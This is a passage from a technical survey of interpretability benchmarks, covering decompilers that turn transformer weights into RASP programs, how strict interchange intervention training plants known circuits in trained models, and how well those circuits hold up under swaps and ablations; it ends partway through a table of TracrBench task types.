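The decompiler that Thurnherr and Riesen trained is a network that takes in a transformer's weight matrices and writes RASP. Its design is similar to that of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, which turns sound into text. Each item in the decompiler's input is one matrix, along with its shape, its function and its place in the transformer. The decompiler writes each line of the program as an operation and up to three inputs. An earlier master's thesis, *Inverse Tracr* (2023), also explored ways to learn this translation.

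Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new random programs. It reproduced 26% of them exactly, but 73% of its programs gave the same outputs as the originals, and 91% compiled.

Many of the decompiler's programs therefore differed from the originals but were equivalent to them. In one case, the original took the absolute value of a variable, while the decompiler's version kept positive values and replaced all others with 0. The variable was a count, which is never negative, so both versions did the same thing. Two such programs can even compile to identical weights, and then no decompiler could determine which was the original.

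The decompiler did worse when Thurnherr and Riesen had it predict each part of a program from the correct earlier parts instead of its own predictions. It got slightly more programs exactly right (30%), but only 60% of its programs compiled and only 41% were equivalent to the originals. They think it did worse because it did not receive its own earlier predictions as input, and so could not make later lines fit them.

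These results apply only to compiled transformers, which have sparse, regular weights. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it could decompile, so it cannot be used on large models unless that ratio becomes much smaller.

A more recent method works on small transformers trained in the usual way. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite the transformer as a program without training a decompiler. They use their own version of RASP, which also allows unequal attention weights. The rewriting is exact if a simpler, linear operation can replace layer normalisation. They then remove the parts that have little effect on the output and, where they can, replace the rest with simple standard operations.

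The first version of a program can be very long because it has a separate variable for every path through the model. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first version had 16,201,616 lines, and the removal step reduced it to three.

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the short program matched the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. Success depended on whether the model had learned a general solution, which they checked by training models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and testing them on inputs of up to 150. Decompilation worked for the eight algorithmic tasks where they found models that could handle the longer inputs, and failed for the three where no model could. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules such as balanced parentheses, it worked for 9 of the 14 languages whose models could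 handle longer inputs and for none of the other three.

Some of the extracted programs differ from what a person would write in RASP. The sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compiled counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, while the one that Huang and colleagues extracted finds the smallest number larger than the one the model has just written. This is partly because Huang and colleagues' model writes the sorted list one number at a time, while a RASP program outputs all positions at once. Extracted programs could give future suites algorithms that trained transformers have learned.

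## How strict interchange intervention training plants a circuit

Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to match both the outputs and the internal computation of compiled ones, in order to combine known circuits with more natural weights. Their method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), extends an older method that enforces the chosen circuit but does not constrain the rest of the model.

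### Interchange intervention training

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) introduced the older method, interchange intervention training (IIT). It starts from a high-level model, a small program or diagram whose intermediate steps are named variables. The low-level model is the neural network that is trained to work the same way. An alignment, Π, specifies which parts of the network must play the role of each variable.

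Each training example performs the same interchange intervention on both models. Both run on a base input b, but one variable V of the high-level model and the aligned nodes Π(V) of the network take the values they have on a source input s. After this paired swap, the two models should give the same output. If IntInv(M, b, s, V) is the output of model M on b when V comes from s, then

IIT loss = Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)) ).

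H is the high-level model, L is the low-level model, and the sum is over pairs of inputs. "Loss" is an ordinary measure of error, such as the squared difference for numbers.

The program pair_balance subtracts the fraction of closing parentheses so far from the fraction of opening ones. At the end of "(()", the fractions are 2/3 and 1/3, so the output is 1/3. At the end of ")))", they are 0 and 1, so the output is −1. If an interchange intervention replaces the first input's opening fraction with the second's, the output should be 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Neither input produces this output on its own, so computing the right output for each input is not enough to pass the test, and the network has to keep the two fractions in separate places.

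### A network that is right for the wrong reasons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden values:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. When both inputs are true, the sum is 0.5 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05, so the output is "true". The other three input combinations give negative sums, so its output is correct on every input.

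In the high-level model, one variable holds p, another holds q, and the output is true if both are true. The alignment pairs p with h₁ and q with h₂. Suppose only q is true in the base input and only p is true in the source input. Taking the first variable from the source makes both variables true, so the high-level model outputs "true". In the network, the same swap changes h₁ to 0.45 and leaves h₂ at 0.5. This gives 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false".

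Ordinary tests cannot reveal this fault, because no input produces 0.45 and 0.5 together. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, making 32 swaps. The network gets six of them wrong, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the two models agree, is 81.25%. A single training step on one failed swap raised the IIA to 100%. The step changed the weights only slightly (0.45 became 0.5012, for example), and the network still gave the right answer on all four inputs.

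In a larger network, the error signal from a swap travels back through both the base run and the source run. Both runs use the weights that come before the swapped nodes, so those weights receive an update from each.

Geiger and colleagues wanted networks that generalise better, not test models for interpretability. In one of their experiments, a network saw four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top left digit determined which of the other three to report. The researchers left certain digits out of certain positions during training, then tested the network on images with those digits in those positions. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 99.1% on the training images and 0% on the test images. IIT raised the test accuracy to 93.9%, and the IIA on test images from 20.6% to 94.9%. When IIT did not also swap values between different positions in the grid, test accuracy was 0.09%.

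### The nodes that IIT ignores

IIT only ever swaps aligned nodes. A transformer usually has many others, and the IIT loss does not check what they do.

Gupta and colleagues explain the problem with a high-level model that computes 3x + 2 and a low-level model with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the low-level model outputs n₁ + n₂ + n₃, where

n₁ = 3x + 2, n₂ = x, n₃ = −x.

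Only n₁ is aligned. The other two nodes cancel out, so the output is always correct. The table shows what happens with base 1 and source 3.

| Node swapped | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Output | Output it should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| n₁ | 11 | 1 | −1 | 11 | 11 |
| n₂ | 5 | 3 | −1 | 7 | 5 |
| n₃ | 5 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

IIT tests only the swap of n₁, which gives the correct 11. The IIT loss is therefore zero for every pair of inputs, although n₂ and n₃ both affect the output. A circuit-finding method that included them would describe the model accurately, but including them would count as a mistake under the answer key.

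Part of the circuit's computation can also move to an unaligned node. Suppose the aligned node outputs only 2x + 2, and a later, unaligned node works out x from this value and adds it. When the source input has x = 3, the swap changes the aligned node's output to 8, the later node adds 3, and the total is again the correct 11. The IIT loss is zero, even though the aligned node does only part of the computation assigned to it in the answer key.

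Geiger and colleagues proved that if the IIT loss is zero, the high-level model is a "causal abstraction" of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. In a later retrospective, Gupta points out that the proof covers only interventions on aligned nodes. The formal definition that Geiger and colleagues cite also covers interventions on the other nodes, and a network can fail to meet it even with an IIT loss of zero, as the network in the table does.

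### The strictness and behaviour losses

SIIT closes this gap by swapping unaligned nodes too. Since these nodes should play no part in the task, the output should stay correct for the base input:

strictness loss = Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(L, b, s, V) ),

where y_b is the correct output for b, and V is now a node of the low-level model that is not aligned with anything.

In the example, swapping n₂ gives 7 instead of the correct 5, a squared error of 4. Training can reduce this error by making the node's output smaller. If n₂ were cx and n₃ were −cx, the same swap would give 5 + 2c, with a squared error of 4c². This is zero only when c is zero, so the loss pushes both nodes towards having no effect.

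SIIT also has a behaviour loss, which Geiger and colleagues had already suggested. It compares the model's output with the correct one when nothing is swapped:

behaviour loss = Σ Loss( y_b, L(b) ).

This keeps the model accurate in normal use, because a model could otherwise become good at handling swaps and worse at the task itself.

An unaligned node can still add a constant, because swapping in its value from another input changes nothing. If n₁ is 3x − 2 and n₂ is always 4, their sum, 3x + 2, is correct and all three losses are zero. Only another kind of intervention, such as zero ablation, would show that the model relies on n₂. The strictness loss also applies only to inputs like those in the training data, so a node that doesn't affect the output on those inputs may still affect it on others.

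Gupta and colleagues tried other ways to keep unaligned nodes out of the computation, such as freezing their weights or blocking the error signal outside the circuit, but none worked as well as the strictness loss. Gupta suspects this was partly because the models had small residual streams. Training starts from random weights, so even a frozen node writes noise to the residual stream, and with so few dimensions this noise overlaps with the circuit's own values. The strictness loss instead made the outputs of some unaligned nodes much smaller.

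### The algorithm step by step

The original version of SIIT repeats the following steps for each batch of base and source inputs:

1. Pick a random variable in the high-level model and look up the nodes aligned with it.
2. Run the high-level model on the base, with this variable taken from the source. The high-level model never changes, so this step computes no gradients.
3. Run the low-level model on the base, with the aligned nodes taken from the source.
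4. Compare the two outputs, multiply the loss by the IIT weight, and update the low-level model.
5. Pick a random unaligned node and run the low-level model on the base with this node taken from the source.
6. Compare the output with the correct output for the base, multiply the loss by the strictness weight, and update the model again.
7. Run the low-level model on the base without any swap, compare the output with the correct one, multiply the loss by the behaviour weight, and update the model a third time.

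The loop ends when the model passes its tests or the training budget runs out.

For frac_prevs, the high-level model is the compiled transformer, whose circuit has one MLP that marks each "x" and one head that averages the marks. The model to be trained has two layers, each with four heads and one MLP. Two of these ten nodes are aligned with the circuit, leaving eight unaligned.

Suppose the base is "x a x x" and the source is "a a x a". If step 1 picks the MLP, the high-level model averages the source's marks, which are 0, 0, 1 and 0. This gives 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, and the low-level model should output the same numbers when its MLP is swapped. Step 5 then swaps one of the eight unaligned nodes, such as a spare head in the first layer, and the output should be the base's usual one, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. In step 7 nothing is swapped, and the output should be the same as in step 5.

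Together, these steps control which job each node does, but not how the node does it. The trained MLP can represent the marks in any directions of the residual stream that the head can read. An aligned head can do its job through where it attends, the values it moves, or both.

### How InterpBench applies the method

For each task based on a RASP program, Gupta and colleagues used the compiled transformer as the high-level model. They matched each compiled layer to the layer at the same position in the new model, its MLP to that layer's MLP, and each of its heads to a randomly chosen head in that layer. They chose heads at random so that a circuit-finding method cannot do well by always favouring, say, the first head.

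The new models have up to four heads per layer, each half as large as in the compiled model. The residual stream's size is the head size times the number of heads, and each MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream. For example, the frac_prevs model has heads of size 3, a 12-dimensional residual stream and MLPs of width 48.

Gupta and colleagues trained on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, depending on the task, and validated on another sample one fifth as large. They used cross-entropy loss for tasks with categorical answers and squared error for tasks with numerical ones. They optimised with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, in batches of 512. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU.

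The IIT and behaviour losses both had a weight of 1. The strictness weight varied by task. Among the 16 models in the main evaluation, it was 0.4 for nine, 0.5 for one, 1 for five, and 10 for frac_prevs.

Training stopped only when a model scored 100% on both IIA and strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) on the validation inputs. SIIA measures how often the output stays the same when unaligned nodes are swapped. Perfect scores on these samples do not guarantee a perfect model, and Gupta and colleagues tested the finished models separately.

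The paper gives a fixed learning rate of 0.001 for all 16 models, but the released settings have not always matched it. *Update metadata*, posted by iarcuschin (the Hugging Face account of InterpBench co-author Iván Arcuschin), contains an early list of 16 program-based models, five of which have a rate of 0.01. That list also differs from the paper's in some of its cases and strictness weights, so it probably describes an earlier round of training. The settings file released with each model is the better starting point for retraining it.

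The IOI model needed a different setup because its circuit does not come from a compiled program. Gupta and colleagues wrote a high-level model consisting of a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover head. They aligned each of these with a whole layer of a six-layer transformer with four heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They applied the IIT and strictness losses only to the last token, where the model has to predict the right name, and an ordinary cross-entropy loss to the other tokens. Since the last token is only one of many, they multiplied its two losses by 10.

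### How much the settings matter

The IIT and strictness losses can conflict. Gupta and colleagues varied the strictness weight on four randomly chosen tasks, training for at most 10 epochs. A weight of 0.5, half that of each of the other two losses, worked best on average. Lower weights reduced the SIIA because they penalized the effects of unaligned nodes less, while higher weights reduced the IIA. The scores fell by as much as 20% at weights below 0.5 but by no more than 10% at weights above it, so setting the weight too high seems safer than too low.

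The average doesn't show the large differences between tasks. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained models for seven tasks with several strictness weights and 10 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices. After 20 passes through the data, results for some tasks varied by 1% or less, while others varied by 4% to 5%. Some models had not reached 100%. They might have reached it with more training, but a strictness weight that works for one task may still need changing for another.

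The later models show signs of such adjustments. Of the ten models in *Add new models*, another upload by iarcuschin, six have a strictness weight of 1 and a seed of 67, and four have a weight of 0.7 and a seed of 92. It looks as if the second combination was used for tasks where the first had failed, although the upload includes no explanation of the choice. If so, the finished suite makes SIIT seem more likely to work on the first attempt than it is. Other researchers have also had trouble with SIIT. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that 21 of 30 new models trained with it failed to reproduce their programs' behaviour.

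### One loss instead of three

After their main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues added 69 models, which they trained with a modified version of the method. Most of the changes come from *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024).

| Setting | 16 main models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per batch | three, one for each loss | one, for the sum of the losses |
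| Adam's beta values | 0.9 and 0.999 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Unaligned nodes swapped | one at a time | each with probability 1/2 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 throughout | falls from 0.001 to 0.0002 |
| IIT weight | 1 | 1 |
| Behaviour weight | 1 | 0.4 |
| Strictness weight | 0.4 to 10 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Batch size | 512 | 256 |
| Score needed to stop early | 100% | 99.9% |

The original algorithm updates the model three times per batch, each time using only one of the losses. Anders and Garriga-Alonso found this troubling because each step moves towards the minimum of a different function. A step that reduces the strictness loss may undo some of the progress on the IIT loss. Adding the losses together leaves a single function to minimise.

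Gupta and colleagues had already tried a single summed loss and found that it worked worse. Anders and Garriga-Alonso got the same result with Adam's default settings, and suspected that the cause was Adam's use of gradients from earlier steps. Adam scales each step using a running average of past squared gradients, and its second beta value controls how quickly old gradients fade. At the default value of 0.999, a gradient from 100 steps ago still has about 90% of its original influence (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), while at 0.9 it has practically none. Lowering this value alone made training with the summed loss succeed. That fits their explanation, but they did not test it in any other way.

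Anders and Garriga-Alonso also reduced the behaviour weight from 1 to 0.4, the same as their strictness weight. Both losses reward the right answer for the base input, but the behaviour loss lets the model use every node, while the strictness loss penalises reliance on unaligned ones. They saw no reason to favour the behaviour loss. They kept the IIT weight at 1, more than the other two combined, because they considered matching the high-level model the hardest part of training.

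Another change made the stopping rule more reliable. The earlier code computed the IIA for only one aligned node in each validation batch, so a high score could partly reflect which nodes were chosen. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tested every aligned node and averaged the results.

### Backup behaviour

The change to how SIIT picks unaligned nodes addresses a possible loophole. The original algorithm swaps only one unaligned node at a time and leaves the others intact, so a model could learn backup behaviour, in which some nodes compensate for a change in another. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit do something similar when the regular name movers are disabled.

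Anders and Garriga-Alonso imagine a model with one head in the circuit and two spare heads. All three might compute the same value, and a later MLP could use whichever value at least two of them share. Swapping one spare head's output would then change nothing, although both spare heads take part in the computation. But the IIT loss would penalize a simple majority vote like this. If the output of the circuit's own head were swapped, the two spare heads would still form a majority, and the model's output would not change as it should.

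A slightly different combination passes all the original tests. Suppose the model outputs

3x + 2 + (u − x)(v − x),

where an aligned node supplies 3x + 2, and u and v are unaligned nodes that both equal x. The remaining x's come directly from the base input, so no swap affects them. Normally both brackets are zero and the output is correct. With base 1 and source 3, the possible swaps give:

| Unaligned nodes swapped | Calculation | Output |
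|---|---|---|
| none | 5 + (1 − 1)(1 − 1) | 5 |
| u | 5 + (3 − 1)(1 − 1) | 5 |
| v | 5 + (1 − 1)(3 − 1) | 5 |
| u and v | 5 + (3 − 1)(3 − 1) | 9 |

Swapping only u does not change the output, because the bracket with v is still zero and cancels the change. The same is true of swapping only v. Swapping the aligned node gives the correct 11, because both brackets stay at zero. The IIT loss, the behaviour loss and the original strictness loss are therefore all zero for any base and source. The output's dependence on u and v can be detected only by swapping both together.

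The new version swaps each unaligned node independently with probability 1/2, so it swaps both u and v in a quarter of cases, however many other nodes there are. In those cases, the output is 9 instead of 5, a squared error of 16. The average strictness loss for this pair of inputs is therefore 4, so training now penalizes the dependence.

Swapping random subsets of the unaligned nodes works better than always swapping all of them, which can miss a fault. In the earlier example, where n₂ = x and n₃ = −x, swapping both nodes gives 5 + 3 − 3 = 5, which is correct. The fault shows only when one is swapped without the other, and random subsets include both kinds of swap.

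Random sampling also avoids having to try every combination of swaps, covering only a small fraction of them at each step. The frac_prevs model has eight unaligned nodes, which can be swapped in 255 combinations, and each further node roughly doubles that number. Sampling can still miss faults that appear only when many particular nodes change together, because such combinations rarely come up. Three given nodes are all swapped in one eighth of cases, and ten in about one in a thousand.

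Anders and Garriga-Alonso raise backup behaviour as a possibility but do not show that any InterpBench model learned it. Still, Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation with single swaps, so nothing in that training would have discouraged it.

### Planting several circuits in one model

Anders and Garriga-Alonso made these changes while working on the harder problem of building models with known circuits whose neurons might respond to several unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do. They trained several circuits into one transformer, because a language model performs many tasks and each InterpBench model performs only one. The circuits shared MLPs, but each kept its own attention heads.

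They wrote high-level models by hand for four tasks, including checking whether parentheses balance and removing repeated letters. They first planted each circuit in a separate transformer to check that it could be learned, then combined the circuits. In a combined model, every input starts with a token that identifies the task, and one otherwise unused head is assigned to read it.

Swaps between tasks could leave the high-level model with no correct answer. For example, if the base is a string of parentheses and the source is a string of letters, taking the task token from the source means the model has to remove repeated letters from a string of parentheses. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced each token that did not belong to the task with a random one that did, so that the high-level model could always produce an output.

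The choice of training inputs also mattered. Almost all random strings of parentheses are unbalanced, so a model can be about 99% accurate by always answering "unbalanced". Most swaps between such strings also leave the answer unchanged, so they do little to train the model's internal steps. Balance depends on two conditions: no closing parenthesis may come before its partner, and the string must have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Anders and Garriga-Alonso built a training set with many strings that met one condition but not the other, so that swapping an intermediate result would change the answer more often.

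They released the combined models but did not have time to check whether the neurons in the shared MLPs respond to more than one task.

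## Checking that a trained model uses its planted circuit

Gradient descent rarely brings every loss to exactly zero, so a model trained with SIIT may not fully use the circuit that InterpBench lists for it. Unlike a compiled transformer's weights, a trained model's weights don't show the circuit directly, so the only way to check is to intervene on the nodes and see how the output changes. Gupta and colleagues did this with four measures based on swaps, then repeated some of the tests with mean and zero ablation, which were not used in training.

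### Four measures

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often the trained model L agrees with the high-level model H after a swap of aligned nodes:

IIA = average of 1[ IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)) = IntInv(H, b, s, V) ].

Here 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The average runs over base inputs b, source inputs s and high-level variables V. A low IIA means that some circuit node doesn't do its assigned job. The measure never swaps nodes outside the circuit, so even a high IIA gives no information about them.

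Strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) covers those nodes. It is how often the output is still y_b, the correct output for the base, after a swap of one of them:

SIIA = average of 1[ IntInv(L, b, s, V) = y_b ],

where V is now an unaligned node of the trained model. SIIA detects outside nodes that pass on information about the input, but not those that add a constant. Because it is an average, it can also hide one bad node among many good ones. If a model has eight outside nodes, and swapping one of them spoils 3% of outputs while the other seven have no effect, its SIIA is still 99.6%.

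The node effect avoids this problem by measuring each node separately. It is the share of swaps of a node V that make the output wrong:

effect of V = average of 1[ IntInv(L, b, s, V) ≠ y_b ].

For tasks with numerical answers, Gupta and colleagues count an output as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. A node outside the circuit should have an effect of 0. A node in the circuit should have about the same effect as its counterpart in the compiled model, and that effect can be less than 1. In frac_prevs, for example, replacing the MLP's marks for "x a x x" with those for "x b x x" changes nothing, because "a" and "b" both get a 0. The node effect shows only that a node matters, so checking whether it does the right job requires the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

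The fourth measure uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The normalised KL divergence of a node V is

d = [ KL(IntInv(L, b, s, V), y_b) − KL(L(b), y_b) ] / [ KL(L(s), y_b) − KL(L(b), y_b) ].

The numerator is how much further the output moves from the correct answer when V is swapped. The denominator is how much further it moves when the source replaces the whole input. A value of 0 means that swapping V adds no error, and a value of 1 means that it adds as much error as replacing the whole input.

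Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on the base, 0.9 after the swap, and 0.01 when it runs on the source. The divergence from a single right answer is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability, so

d = (0.105 − 0.010) / (4.605 − 0.010) ≈ 0.02.

The node effect would be 0 here, because the right answer is still the most probable one. The KL measure can detect shifts that are too small to change the answer. But it works only for categorical answers, and it becomes unstable when the base and the source have the same correct answer, because its denominator is then close to zero.

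### Compiled, IIT and SIIT models compared

To see what the strictness loss adds, Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of models with its weight set to zero, which amounts to plain IIT. These models also reached 100% IIA on the validation inputs, so their circuit nodes passed the same test as those of the SIIT models.

On seven randomly chosen tasks, the IIT models consistently had some nodes outside the circuit with large effects, while those in the compiled and SIIT models had little or no effect. Normalised KL divergence showed a similar pattern on five categorical tasks. Most IIT models had high values outside the circuit, while the SIIT models had a clear gap between circuit nodes and the rest. The KL values varied more than the node effects, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to training for the right answer rather than for a particular distribution.

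In all 16 SIIT models of the main evaluation, the median node outside the circuit had an effect of 0.00. The largest effect of any outside node was 0.09, in case 3 (frac_prevs), followed by 0.04 in case 21, which extracts the unique tokens from a string. In 11 of the models, every circuit node had an effect of 1.00. The separate IOI model, unlike GPT-2 small, also had a clear gap between the two groups, with effects of at least 0.48 inside the circuit and at most 0.001 outside it.

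The effect of 0.09 in case 3 is hard to reconcile with the stopping rule. The model has eight outside nodes, so this effect alone would lower the SIIA to about 99%, yet training was supposed to continue until the SIIA reached 100%. The two measurements may have used different inputs or different tolerances for numerical answers.

Case 8, which copies its input, has the opposite problem because one of its circuit nodes has an effect of 0.00. The model can still have a perfect IIA if the matching node in the compiled model also has no effect, for example because it outputs the same thing for every input. But a circuit-finding method that relies on swaps can't detect such a node, and will lose points for leaving it out.

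The 16 main models all met their target of 100% on both IIA and SIIA, but only nine of the 69 later models reached that score when rounded to three decimal places. The lowest IIA is 99.900%, in case 25, which normalises token frequencies, and the lowest SIIA is 99.623%, in case 7, which counts how often each token occurs. Because the later models were trained to withstand swaps of several outside nodes at once, a slightly lower score doesn't mean their circuits are less well isolated.

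A released model file may also not work, even if the paper reports high scores for the model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* excludes one InterpBench entry from its experiments because the released model is defective.

### Mean and zero ablation

A model trained with swaps could pass tests that use swaps and still fail tests that use other interventions. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated one node at a time, the results hardly changed. Nodes outside the circuit had effects close to zero, and the largest was again 0.09 in case 3.

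Under zero ablation, the outside nodes still had no effect in eight of the 16 models, but at least one had an effect in each of the other eight. The outside nodes had by far the largest effects in Case 4, the pair_balance program, where the median was 0.75 and a quarter of the nodes had effects of 0.96 or more. The effects of the circuit nodes in this model ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, so zero ablation alone could not separate the circuit from the rest of the model.

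Gupta and colleagues also ablated all the nodes outside the circuit at once. If the circuit alone produced the models' outputs, accuracy should have stayed close to 1. The table gives the results for half of the models.

| Case | Task | Accuracy after mean ablation | Accuracy after zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | running fraction of "x" | 0.000 | 0.131 |
| 4 | fraction of opening minus closing parentheses | 0.525 | 0.248 |
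| 8 | copy the input | 0.632 | 0.634 |
| 26 | repeat each token incrementally | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| 19 | remove consecutive duplicates | 0.829 | 0.527 |
| 37 | reverse each word, with exceptions | 0.837 | 0.548 |
| 20 | detect spam keywords | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 36 | classify tokens by their emojis | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only cases 3 and 4 of the 16 have numerical answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-ablation results may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but they offer three other explanations for the failures: constant contributions, the strict tolerance for numerical answers, and activations unlike any the models normally produce.

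### Can constant outputs explain the failures?

The strictness loss allows nodes outside the circuit to add constants. Zero ablation removes these constants, which can make the answer wrong even though the nodes carry no information.

To support this explanation, Gupta and colleagues measured the size of each node's output. They report that most nodes outside the circuit with a large zero-ablation effect have small outputs that vary little. Their example is a head in the last layer of case 3, with an effect of 0.42 and an average output size of 1.51 ± 0.55. That output varies a lot for a node that is supposed to be constant, although the variation may not affect later parts of the model. They also say they don't understand the role of an MLP in the last layer of case 11, which has an effect of 0.11.

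Zero ablation can also miss nodes that matter. In case 20, setting circuit nodes to zero never changed the answer, although swapping them always did. This supports the common view that zero ablation is unreliable, and it makes the table's 0.995 for this case weak evidence.

Constant outputs cannot explain the failures under mean ablation, however, because the average of a constant is the constant itself. The accuracy of 0 in case 3 suggests that its outside nodes vary with the input, and that this variation affects the answer when all of them are ablated together. This reasoning assumes that the average is taken separately at each position. If one average were used for all positions, a node could output a different constant at each position, and ablation would change those outputs even though a swap would preserve them.

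### Does the tolerance explain them?

Gupta and colleagues expect ablation to reduce performance more on numerical tasks because an answer that is off by just 0.05 counts as wrong. In a categorical task, the scores can shift a good deal without changing which answer ranks first.

The tolerance may also explain how the outside nodes of case 3 can look harmless one at a time but not together. If each of the eight nodes shifted the answer by 0.04, no single shift would count as an effect. If all eight shifts were in the same direction, they would add up to 0.32.

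When Gupta and colleagues raised the tolerance for case 3, accuracy after mean-ablating all the outside nodes recovered:

| Tolerance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 28.9% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% |

The recovery shows that the ablated model is usually not wildly wrong, but errors of 0.1 to 0.25 are large in this task because the correct answer is a fraction between 0 and 1. At a tolerance of 0.5 the test is practically meaningless, because a model that always answered 0.5 would always pass.

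The tolerance also doesn't apply to cases 8 and 26, which have categorical answers and still lose more than a third of their accuracy. In both models, ablating or swapping any single node outside the circuit changes at most about 1% of answers. Backup behaviour would produce this pattern, and training with single swaps would not have prevented that behaviour. But many small shifts in the scores could also produce the pattern, and the published figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

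### Do unusual activations explain them?

Ablating many nodes at once can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. A circuit node may then fail because its input is unlike anything it received in training, even if it doesn't normally need information from the ablated nodes. Gupta and colleagues expect the same problem in realistic models.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) discusses similar objections to mean ablation, including that its effects on performance can be unpredictable, but uses it anyway. One reason is that it leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching, which inserts values from another input. A failure under mean ablation is therefore some evidence against a circuit, though not proof that the circuit is wrong. Mean ablation also does not always reduce accuracy, which stayed at 100% in case 36.

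A fairer test would replace all the outside nodes at once with values they produce on real inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran this test on ten InterpBench models, chosen for their large circuits and categorical answers. They used 100 held-out inputs per model and, for each, took the replacement values from three other inputs. The models still gave their normal answers in 97.33% to 100% of cases.

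This is good evidence that those ten circuits can do their tasks almost alone. The weakest result, for case 111, is less convincing than it looks because the task is to return the last element of a sequence and fill the other places with zeros, so most of the answer is always the same. When Geng and colleagues randomly exchanged about three quarters of this circuit's edges for edges outside it, the model still gave about 90% of its normal answers. In the eight other models where they could make the same change, only 3% to 11% of the normal answers remained.

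All ten models are among the later 69, which were trained to withstand joint swaps. So the result doesn't show what went wrong in cases 3, 4, 8 and 26, which Gupta and colleagues trained with single swaps. Running the same test on those models would show whether the nodes outside their circuits matter under ordinary activations or only under averages and zeros.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that if a model has redundant components, a small circuit can fully account for its behaviour and still miss some of the components that contribute to it. Training with joint swaps makes the later InterpBench models less likely to have such contributors outside the planted circuit.

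### In what sense the circuit is known

The evidence that the models use their listed circuits is strongest for inputs like those used in training, and random sampling can leave rare kinds of input almost untested. A researcher who evaluates a method on hand-picked or unusual inputs should first check that nodes outside the circuit still have no effect on the model's output for those inputs.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the type of intervention. For the 16 main models, it is good for swaps of one outside node at a time, weaker for swaps of several, and poor in some cases for zero ablation. If a circuit-finding method uses zero ablation and marks an outside node of case 4 as important, the marking may be correct, because the model may rely on that node's constant output, but InterpBench would still count it as a mistake.

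SIIT also does not control how an attention head uses its query, key and value inputs, because it swaps the output of the whole head. The trained frac_prevs head, for example, could use the marks for "x" in its keys as well as in its values. Gupta and colleagues therefore score circuit-finding methods by comparing circuits at the level of whole heads.

The list of edges likewise comes from the compiled program, not from tests of each edge in the trained model. Swapping nodes constrains the edges indirectly. In frac_prevs, for example, the MLP cannot send part of the answer straight to the output, because swapping only the head would then leave that part unchanged and make the result wrong. But node swaps cannot show that every listed edge matters or that no other edge does.

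Geng and colleagues converted node-based circuits for a program that works with edges. Keeping only the listed edges could have cut off contributions that the circuit's nodes normally make, so they kept every edge that leaves a circuit node. This increased the circuit of case 113 from 30 edges to 587. Many of these edges may be unnecessary, so 587 may overstate how many the model uses. In the ten models they kept, the converted circuits gave the same answers as the node-based originals. They left out one IOI model because they could not get its conversion to work.

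SIIT also does not determine how the weights carry out each step. Sun and Toneva used it to plant the same program in models with two to six layers, two to eight attention heads, and embedding dimensions (the width of the residual stream) from 32 to 2,048. Such models can share a high-level algorithm but have very different weights.

This matters when researchers use the suites to test explanations as well as circuits. For AgenticInterpBench, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*). They used the alignment to match each trained component to a variable in the RASP program, then described that variable's role. A high IIA supports these labels, because the component must pass on the right information for the output to be correct after a swap. But the labels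 describe the program's steps, and a trained component may also do work that doesn't affect the output.

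## What tasks and circuits the suites cover

Most tasks in both suites are small operations on short sequences, such as doubling every number or counting how often each token occurs. The suites contain far fewer distinct circuits than tasks, because programs that compute quite different things often use the same components and connections.

### The tasks in TracrBench

Every TracrBench program turns a sequence of up to 10 elements into another of the same length. Most of the 121 programs contain 3 to 10 RASP functions, typically about 6, counting each use of the input tokens and the positions. A few are much longer, with up to 43. The compiled models have up to 2.7 million parameters.

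Thurnherr and Scheurer describe 101 of the tasks in an appendix. They fall into five rough groups:

| What the task demands | Examples |
|---|---|
| A function of each token alone | cosine, cube, factorial, whether a number is prime |
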